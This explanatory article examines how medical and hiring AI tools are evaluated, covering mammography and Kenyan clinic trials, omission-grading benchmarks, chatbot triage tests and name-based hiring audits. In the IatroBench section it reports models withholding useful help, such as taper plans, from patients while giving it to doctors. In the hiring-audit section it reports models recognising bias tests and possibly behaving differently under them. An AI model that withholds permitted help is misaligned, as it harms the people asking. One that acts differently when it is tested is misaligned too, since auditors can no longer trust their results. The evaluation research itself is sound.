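Retrospective checks can still expose a poor product. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the warnings of a model from Epic, a US supplier of hospital records software, with what happened to patients at one Michigan health system. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalizations. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an earlier version. A study like this can show that a model performs badly, but testing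 whether an AI tool improves care requires a comparison with care that does not use it, which several teams have now made in randomized trials.

### The MASAI trial

The largest completed trial of this kind is MASAI, from Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported its main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The analysis includes 105,915 of them.

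The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Unlike in the Norwegian scenario, at least one radiologist therefore read every examination. The reading workload still fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
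|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the results ruled out a larger increase in interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported reading passed, though narrowly.

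The same interval includes 1, so chance could explain the whole 12% decrease. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Lund University, which ran the trial, announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but the trial established that Sweden could cut its radiologists' reading by almost half without a large rise in interval cancers, not that AI prevents them.

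Deciding whether the increase the study failed to rule out would be acceptable requires a value judgment. A 20% increase would mean about 19 more interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group. A health service that cannot hire enough radiologists may be more willing to accept that risk than one that has plenty.

The rise in sensitivity (p = 0.031) is less likely to be due to chance, but the rise shows less about misses than it seems to. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, both those found at screening and interval cancers, that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. So screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomized groups of this size should contain similar numbers of tumors, so most of the extra 76 probably would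 not have come to light within two years.

Some of the extra cancers would have turned up at a later screening, perhaps when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, and doctors call finding these overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were invasive, small and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but slow-growing cancers are often small and contained too. The next screening round would provide better evidence, because the AI group should have fewer tumors left to find if the AI found them early.

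The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers versus 89 in the control group, 38 large ones versus 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes versus 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively, and the categories overlap.

Confirming a true 12% fall would take a far larger trial, with roughly 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the Swedish rate. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England launched a trial in November 2026 that is set to involve nearly 700,000 women. The United Kingdom screens women only every three years, so interval cancers have more time to appear (about 2.9 per 1,000 women in the data Kelly and colleagues used). The English trial could be just large enough if it divides its participants evenly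 and follows them for three years.

### When the AI is already in use

MASAI's result may not apply in countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed 24,427 screenings at a US institution that had adopted a closely related version of the same software. Cancer appeared within a year of a negative screening in 18 women. The AI had rated eight of the 18 examinations as low-risk, and it had marked the tumor in only three. An earlier study by the same group found no significant improvement in cancer detection after the software was introduced.

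Three out of 18 probably makes the AI look worse than it is. The radiologists could see its marks as they worked, so the tumors it marked most clearly were more likely to be found at screening and never became interval cancers. The same thing will happen with any AI that people already rely on, because the cases it helps them catch are not counted among the misses. The Norwegian data don't have this problem because the radiologists had worked without the AI.

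The count also depends on how thoroughly doctors check for cancer afterwards. Nine of the 18 cancers were found because the women were at high risk and were having extra MRI scans. Without those scans, some of the nine would probably not have been found by the one-year cutoff, and the AI's record would have looked better.

A high AI score can also lead to an extra scan when the mammogram looks normal. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whose AI scores suggested a high risk. Those who had an additional MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure" (the trial's term).

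### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

General medicine has no equivalent of the interval cancer, so studies there have often asked physicians to judge the care. AI Consult is a useful case because researchers have measured both the errors physicians identified and patient outcomes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its patient records. As a clinician fills in a record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the entries in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning, for instance about missing vital signs, and the clinician must acknowledge the warning but may overrule it.

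In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians there access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. These figures imply that the physicians saw a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

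When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about diagnostic errors (kappa 0.23). Random disagreement would not by itself favor the group with the tool. A bigger concern is that the physicians judged notes rather than patients, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more may improve the notes more than the care. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

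AI Consult also missed diagnostic errors. The physicians found one in 20.5% of the visits where its final signal for the diagnosis was green, meaning no concerns.

Penda also called patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain that difference, and about 60% of patients had no outcome recorded.

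Follow-up was much better in a randomized trial at Penda's clinics from April to July 2025, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The trial assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or late referral. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with only about 1% of them. Neither the assistants nor the physicians who judged the reported events knew which clinicians had AI Consult.

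Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%), which makes the tool look slightly harmful. But after adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests that the tool cut failures by about a quarter. Both differences could be due to chance.

### How adjustment can reverse a result

The two figures can show opposite effects if the groups contain different mixes of patients. Suppose one clinic treats sicker people than another, and most patients at the first clinic happen to see a clinician with the tool.

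| | Clinic with sicker patients | Clinic with healthier patients | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 98 in 4,000 (2.45%) |
| Without the tool | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate in both clinics, but the combined figures make it look harmful because three-quarters of the patients treated with it came from the clinic where failure was common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

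Something similar probably happened in Kenya. The trial randomized clinicians, not patients, and with only about six clinicians per clinic, the two groups could easily become unbalanced. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. The trial's main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so a clinic or clinician with many failures affected the adjusted figure less than the raw one.

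The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the raw one mixes the tool's effect with the clinic's, but the adjusted figure also depends more on the statistical model. The estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is weaker support than it sounds because the model pulls each clinic's result toward the average.

### Fewer judged errors, but no clear gain for patients

The trial repeated the earlier finding about the quality of notes. In a physician review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. The tool improved the judged quality of care but had no detectable effect on patients.

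The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Suppose instead that the tool cuts failures by 16%, the same proportion as the fall in diagnostic errors, so that the rate drops from 2% to 1.68%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

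where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 0.02 and 0.0168, the result is about 27,700 patients per group. The trial analyzed about 4,700.

Even 27,700 per group is too low, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying by 1.5, which raises the requirement to about 41,500 per group. At its actual size, the trial had only about a 15% chance of detecting a 16% fall.

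A 16% fall is also optimistic because it assumes that failures drop in proportion to errors, but some patients get worse despite perfect care. If errors cause only half of all failures, the expected fall is 8%, and the trial would need about 115,000 patients per group before adjusting for clustering.

Most errors that physicians identify also cause no visible harm within two weeks. In the earlier study, physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. Many common infections clear up regardless of what the clinician records. Like SPADE, a 14-day follow-up also misses harm from diseases that progress slowly, such as high blood pressure.

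Clinicians also did not always follow the advice, and a warning they ignore cannot help the patient. In 1,000 visits with a red warning, they followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Physicians rated about 92% of the warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and considered the clinicians' responses unjustified in 72% of these visits.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool "was safe", which goes further than their data. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital, and such small numbers are compatible with a substantial difference in either direction. In their discussion, they warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety, and they estimate that detecting modest differences in these events would take more than 100,000 patients.

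### What randomization adds

Outcome linkage shows what happened to people after a decision, and randomization helps show what would have happened under a different one. Because MASAI was randomized, both groups would have had about the same number of tumors that were invisible at screening. A difference in interval cancers too large for chance would therefore have to come from how the mammograms were read, and nobody had to decide which cancers a radiologist should have seen. Randomization also addresses the frailty problem in the sepsis studies, since frail patients should be about equally common in both groups.

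Measuring how medical AI affects patients requires both outcome records and a comparison between care with and without the AI. Hovda and colleagues had an excellent registry but no group of women whose radiologists used the AI. Korom and colleagues used random assignment but had outcomes for only about 40% of patients, so they had to rely mainly on judgments of the notes.

Trials with long follow-up are also slow compared with AI development. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results almost five years later, when a newer version of the software was already out. The Kenyan trial followed patients for only two weeks, but newer models had surpassed GPT-4o before its results appeared. A hospital that adopts the current version of either tool has to either assume that the old result still holds or keep a comparison group and continue measuring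 patient outcomes.

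## Can an answer be graded for what it leaves out?

Grading the answer against a list is quicker than following patients. Experts first write down what a good answer to a particular case must contain and estimate how much harm omitting each item could cause. A grader then checks the model's answer for each item. The list serves as a reference answer, which an ordinary output-level classifier lacks.

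The grade measures potential harm. If the experts decided that advice about a fever must name the warning signs of sepsis, all 1,000 answers in the earlier chatbot example would fail, although only ten of the people had sepsis.

### How NOHARM works

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a large benchmark of this kind and revised it in 2026. They started with electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to protect the patients' identities. For each case, specialists selected ten changes that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, producing 1,000 variants in total.

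To build the lists, the team asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations in every case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 options, and three physicians independently rated each one from 1 to 9. Leaving out an option rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Options in between are matters of judgment. For a simple urinary infection, the list might include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, with opioids among the harmful options.

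The further a rating is from the middle of the scale, the greater the potential harm. Omitting an option rated 7 could do mild harm, 8 moderate harm and 9 severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

Language models compare each answer with the list. They agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.78).

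The benchmark's main score gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has four necessary items: one severe, one moderate and two mild. Together they are worth 34 points. An answer that leaves out only the severe item contains three of the four but earns 10 points, or 29%. This is its recall. Its precision, the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, could still be 100%. The overall score combines the two:

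F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here it comes to 45%. An answer with nothing wrong in it can therefore get a poor grade.

### What the systems left out

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

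For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. This adviser had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. It can only err by omission, so a severe omission was possible in about 37 of the 100 cases. If 80% of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it left out something critical in about 20 of those 37 cases, which makes it look weaker than its 24.6% severe-harm rate suggests.

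Some of these omissions may matter less than the scores suggest. Wu and colleagues found that the automatic grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might add without being told. The general-purpose models also did better when the prompt asked for a complete plan, so they could have supplied some of the missing items. The team therefore describes the harm rates as indicators for a selected set of cases, not as rates of real clinical events.

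However, every model did worse on the variants, even though the right advice had not changed. Real patients' records vary at least as much, and nobody checks them for missing details and fills those in, as the team did with its cases.

### Physicians who passed over good advice

Wu and colleagues also tested whether AI advice helps physicians, in a randomized study of 101 US generalists. Each physician wrote management plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The same grader scored the plans against the same lists.

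Access to AI raised the physicians' scores, but many AI systems working alone still scored higher. Some physicians never opened the chat. Those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, much as clinicians in Kenya often disregarded warnings from AI Consult. The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4.

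Grading only the AI's answer would miss this loss. The study shows where the advice disappeared, but the physicians worked on written cases, so it does not show whether any patient would have done better.

### The same question from a patient and a doctor

NOHARM tests advice to doctors, while *IatroBench*, the source of the alprazolam example, mainly tests advice to patients. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios in which the clinically useful answer conflicts with the caution that safety training tends to produce. Six models answered each scenario ten times, giving 3,600 responses.

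Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 pairs, with one version from a patient and the other from a doctor. The omission score runs from 0, for an answer that gives the person a workable way forward, to 4, for one that does not engage with the problem at all. The gap is the patient's score minus the doctor's, so a positive gap means the patient received less help. In the alprazolam case, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.0 when a patient asked for a taper plan and 0.2 when a psychiatrist did.

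The average gap across five models was +0.38. Gringras excluded the sixth, GPT-5.2, because it returned no text for 73 of the 220 requests from doctors, nearly always after using up the permitted response length. GPT-5.2 also had the lowest score of the six for harms of commission. A blank reply contains nothing harmful, so a benchmark that scores only commission would rate it perfectly safe.

A positive gap can mean that a model withholds what it could provide, but the absolute scores matter too. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.53 for patients and 2.15 for doctors, which looks more like a lack of ability. The checklists of necessary actions give better evidence of withholding. On actions likely to trigger safety training, such as supplying a taper plan, the five models scored 68.9% for patients and 82.0% for doctors. On other actions the scores were nearly equal, at 71.2% and 72.9%. A general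 lack of ability would not produce that pattern, though the figures come from only eight of the pairs.

The design has several weaknesses. Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered cautious behavior in at least four models during pilot tests, so the scores do not represent performance on ordinary medical questions. The two versions in each pair differ in wording and in at least one clinical detail, as well as in who is asking, and the doctor's version implies supervision. The reference answers also differ in 14 pairs. The gap therefore measures the effect of the whole framing.

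The main results rest on 785 scores, 540 of which come from a pilot that the registered plan had excluded from the analysis. For the other 245, Gringras kept the omission scores but not the detailed grading, so nobody can recheck the results that depend on that grading.

Readers could disagree about whether the missing taper plan was an error. Ten days is too short for a safe full taper, according to Gringras's own reference answer, and no guideline endorses that schedule. Someone who worries more about unsupervised withdrawal than about an unanswered question could defend Opus's reply.

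### Why an AI judge saw nothing missing

Gringras graded the responses in two ways. In the structured grading, Claude Opus 4.6 checked each response against the list of necessary actions. The primary judge, Gemini 3 Flash, used a rubric with an additional rule. The structured grading found omission harm in 551 of the responses that both graders scored, and the primary judge gave 477 of those (86.6%) a zero. The primary judge also gave a zero to all ten alprazolam replies, those with a taper plan and those without.

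The additional rule capped a response's score at 1 if it offered "at least one concrete, actionable path forward" given the person's stated constraints. The alprazolam patient had not ruled out going to an emergency department, so a refusal that mentioned one satisfied the rule. Such a refusal could even score 0, because the rubric defines 0 as offering a viable path to a solution, and a referral can pass for one. The disclaimer rule in the AILuminate benchmark has a similar effect.

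A human grader would not have solved the problem. Two physicians applied the same rubric to 100 responses, and each agreed with the primary judge about as well as with the other, or better. Both gave zero to a reply that refused the taper plan.

The wording explains only part of the disagreement. When Opus used the primary judge's rubric on a sample of responses, its scores were still 0.50 points higher on average than Gemini's, compared with a difference of 0.91 points between the two original gradings. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of grader matters about as much as the rubric.

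The structured grading may also be too harsh. Only seven responses have scores from physicians as well as from the structured grading. The physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00, compared with 1.43 for the structured grading. The physicians used the more lenient rubric, so the difference does not show which grading was right. Gringras never ran the planned check of the structured grading against physicians.

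Opus also graded its own answers, which affects the ranking of the models. Its gap was +0.65 by its own grading but only +0.06 by the primary judge's grading, which gave Llama 4 the largest gap (+0.83). The average gap under the primary judge was still positive, at +0.22, so the evidence that patients received less is stronger than the evidence about which model withheld the most.

Adding more AI judges does not replace a physician's list of what each answer needs. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm and took the median score for each. The instructions mention incomplete information, but the judges had no such list. Their scores differed widely, and one judge's scores for informational harm were only 0.4 times the panel's average. Taking the median protects against one unusual judge, but if three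 of the five overlook the same missing warning, the median score will not reflect it.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Some tests reduce the list to a single item, how soon the person needs care. Under-triage, or advising less urgent care than the person needs, is then an omission a grader can see directly in the answer.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool the week it launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 short case descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct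 level for each case.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, a figure that many news reports repeated. That is 33 of 64 responses, based on four vignettes covering two conditions. The tool under-triaged in 28 of 32 responses about worsening asthma and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The 52% therefore describes emergencies that are still developing, and mostly reflects one asthma case. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool never under-triaged. Pooling the two sets gives a rate of 17%.

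The asthma replies are still worrying. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes one in which the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure and advised waiting anyway. Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when a crisis-line banner appeared. For one person who described suicidal thoughts and a method, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them.

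An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. The test prompt told the tool to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that a tool that fails with a clear clinical description is unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts patients give.

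### When the answer format changes the score

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated the test on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the original vignettes but varied the wording and the form of the answer. These are the results for the four emergency vignettes:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
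|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation and a letter from A to D | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's message | One letter from A to D | 20.8% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic version of each vignette. ChatGPT Health made one mistake on those four prompts (25%), so the 16.7% for these models does not show that they are three times as safe.

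The 50% figure needs equally careful interpretation. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended care one level below the emergency department. Most told the person to get medical attention the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a blood test was abnormal or could not be done. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the AI judges classified this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe and agreed with the lower level.

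OpenAI's objection therefore has some support. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made the decision depend on something the person had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a question. Grading such an answer as final ignores what the chatbot would advise next. But the experiment did not include a next message, so we can't tell whether a conversation would have led to the right advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which a script supplies the patient's replies.

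A low under-triage rate can also come with frequent over-triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged only 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%, 95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of the study's 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. For people who needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 19.6% of the time. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital never under-triages, so an evaluator has to report both under-triage and over-triage.

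The messages in this test were also unusually informative. They had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to choose the right level.

### From a good answer to a good decision

*Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), a randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested how people fare with a language model when they have to supply the facts themselves. Participants read a medical scenario, discussed it with a model, and decided what the condition was and what to do about it. The models working alone identified the condition 94.9% of the time, according to Gringras. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that participants who consulted the models identified it only about a third of the time, and that 43% chose the right next step. They did no better than the control group.

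Participants left out symptoms or misread the models' replies, according to UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, and the models sometimes fixated on a single term or answered similar descriptions differently. Riddle gives the example of two participants with the same life-threatening condition. One described "the worst headache I've ever had", and the model advised going to the emergency room. The other did not use those words, and the model recommended aspirin and staying at home.

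The trial complicates OpenAI's argument, because these participants did hold conversations and the result was still poor. OpenAI replies that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since corrected some of the problems. A newer model's questions may be better, and people who are ill may describe their symptoms more fully than people acting out a scenario. Until someone repeats the trial with current models, a high score on complete case descriptions is weak evidence that people using a chatbot will make good decisions.

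### What a list cannot catch

A grader can only find omissions that somebody thought to list. Eight language models proposed NOHARM's options. Physicians reviewed them, but an action that no model proposed may still never have reached the list. Experts also disagree about what belongs there. In the psychiatric study, two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time. Look-back studies can reveal warning signs that nobody thought to include.

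Grading answers one by one also does not show whether some groups receive less than others. An evaluator can compare groups by changing the patient's details, but the test may be too small to detect a difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues found under-triage in 19 of 112 responses about Black patients (17.0%) and 16 of 112 about white patients (14.3%), a difference that chance could easily explain. If those were the true rates, an evaluator would need about 2,900 independent responses per group to detect the difference reliably, according to the formula used for the Kenyan trial.

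The list also doesn't cover what happens after the answer. A real patient who received Opus's reply about alprazolam might have found a doctor the next morning, or might have run out of tablets ten days later and had a seizure. The reply would score a 2 under the structured grading in either case.

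## How can evaluators find groups that are passed over?

Suppose a program scores job applications from 0 to 100 and gives one woman's résumé a 71. A recruiter who reads the résumé finds the score reasonable. If men with similar qualifications average two points more, neither the recruiter nor the woman can tell that from her score.

A two-point gap in average scores matters because employers pick from the top of the list. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. If the men's average is two points higher, or 0.2 standard deviations, a randomly chosen woman still outscores a randomly chosen man 44% of the time. But shortlists come from the high end of the curve, where a small shift in the average makes a large proportional difference to the number of people from each group.

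| Share of applicants shortlisted | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.59 |

If the employer takes the top 5%, 301 men and 199 women make the shortlist. If the two groups are equally qualified, about 50 women lost a place, but nobody can identify which women they were.

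### The four-fifths rule

The usual US test for such differences is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, according to Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. An evaluator divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In an example from Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, an employer that makes offers to 25% of women would have to make offers to at least 20% of men to meet the rule. A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can defend the difference by showing that it comes from job-related criteria, as Yu, Park and Moon (2026) explain in *PopResume*.

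The result depends on what share of applicants the employer selects. In the table above, the same scores pass the rule when the employer selects half of the applicants and fail it when the employer selects 5%.

The rule also works badly with small numbers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the employer shortlists ten people. Only a five-five split passes, because six men and four women give a ratio of 0.67. Yet a random draw would produce an uneven split about three times in four. With thousands of applicants, a ratio of 0.85 passes even when chance cannot plausibly explain it. A confidence interval helps in both cases. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.3 for the six-four split, and from about 0.56 to 0.79 for the 301 men and 199 women.

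### Paired audits

Real groups of applicants may differ in education and experience, so a gap in selection rates is not always caused by bias. Evaluators can remove this ambiguity with a paired audit, in which they submit applications that are identical except for one detail, usually the name. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, résumés with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than similar résumés with distinctively Black names.

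Gao, Jiang and Yan ran the same kind of test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They created four pairs of fictional applicants for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

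GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it accepted only the White-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times. The difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names. The audit needed this many pairs because so few received different answers. With 240 pairs, only about 14 would have, and the 95% interval for the gap would have run from roughly −1 to +5 points.

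Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names over White names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

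Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models caused the reversal. This is plausible, but the audit did not test it and included only one model from the older generation. Whatever the cause, an employer that switches to a newer model may start passing over a different group, so it can't rely on an audit of the old model.

A gap in percentage points also means little without the callback rates. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, the rates were roughly 6.5% and 9.7%, a gap of about 3.2 points and a ratio of 0.67. The same gap between 60% and 63.2% would give a ratio of 0.95.

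### When the test itself changes the result

A second large audit found even less name-based bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The two audits conflict less than they may seem to, since most of the gaps Gao and colleagues found in later models were about one point or smaller, and the two teams tested mostly different models.

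Vohra and Ravikiran also show how an audit can fail to measure anything. When they presented one application under four different names, the models ranked all four as equal every time. When asked afterward what the request was for, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. They may have avoided showing bias because the request looked like a test. But they also ranked copies as equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties could be the sensible answer to identical applications. To get usable rankings, the researchers had to spread the names across applications of different quality. When asked an open question about these disguised tests, the models called only 2% of them bias tests.

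The order of the applications mattered about as much as any demographic difference. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. In a different set of tests, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that models favored résumés shown later. With two of the four models, the stronger of two résumés won less than half the time when it came first. If an employer shuffles the order, this effect harms no particular group, but individual applicants still lose a place for no good reason.

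### Bias metrics and actual shortlists

Evaluators often have scores but no record of whom an employer would pick, so they use a bias metric to summarize how scores differ between groups. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) tests whether common metrics predict who gets selected.

Ten open language models scored résumés for four jobs, with names that signaled eight combinations of gender and ethnicity. The researchers then simulated many rounds of hiring in which an employer filled one or two places from a pool with one candidate from each group. A second task used essay grades. A useful metric should be high where the difference in selection rates is large, so the researchers calculated the correlation between the metric and that difference (1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relationship).

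| Metric | What it measures | Correlation, résumés | Correlation, essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | Difference between group averages | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Earth mover's distance | How far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How different the two score distributions are | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | How often members of one group outrank members of the other | 0.86 | 0.94 |

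The first three metrics were nearly useless for résumés. Some models had an average gap close to zero but still selected the groups at very different rates, and more biased models often scored as fairer. Cyberey and colleagues think the distribution of the scores may explain this. The essay scores were fairly evenly spread, but the résumé scores were lopsided and had extreme outliers. A few very low scores can change a group's average without affecting who ranks first.

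The rank-biserial correlation, which the researchers recommend, ignores the size of the gaps. To calculate it, an evaluator compares every member of one group with every member of the other, then subtracts the second group's share of wins from the first group's. In the opening example, men win 56% of the comparisons and women win 44%, which gives about 0.11.

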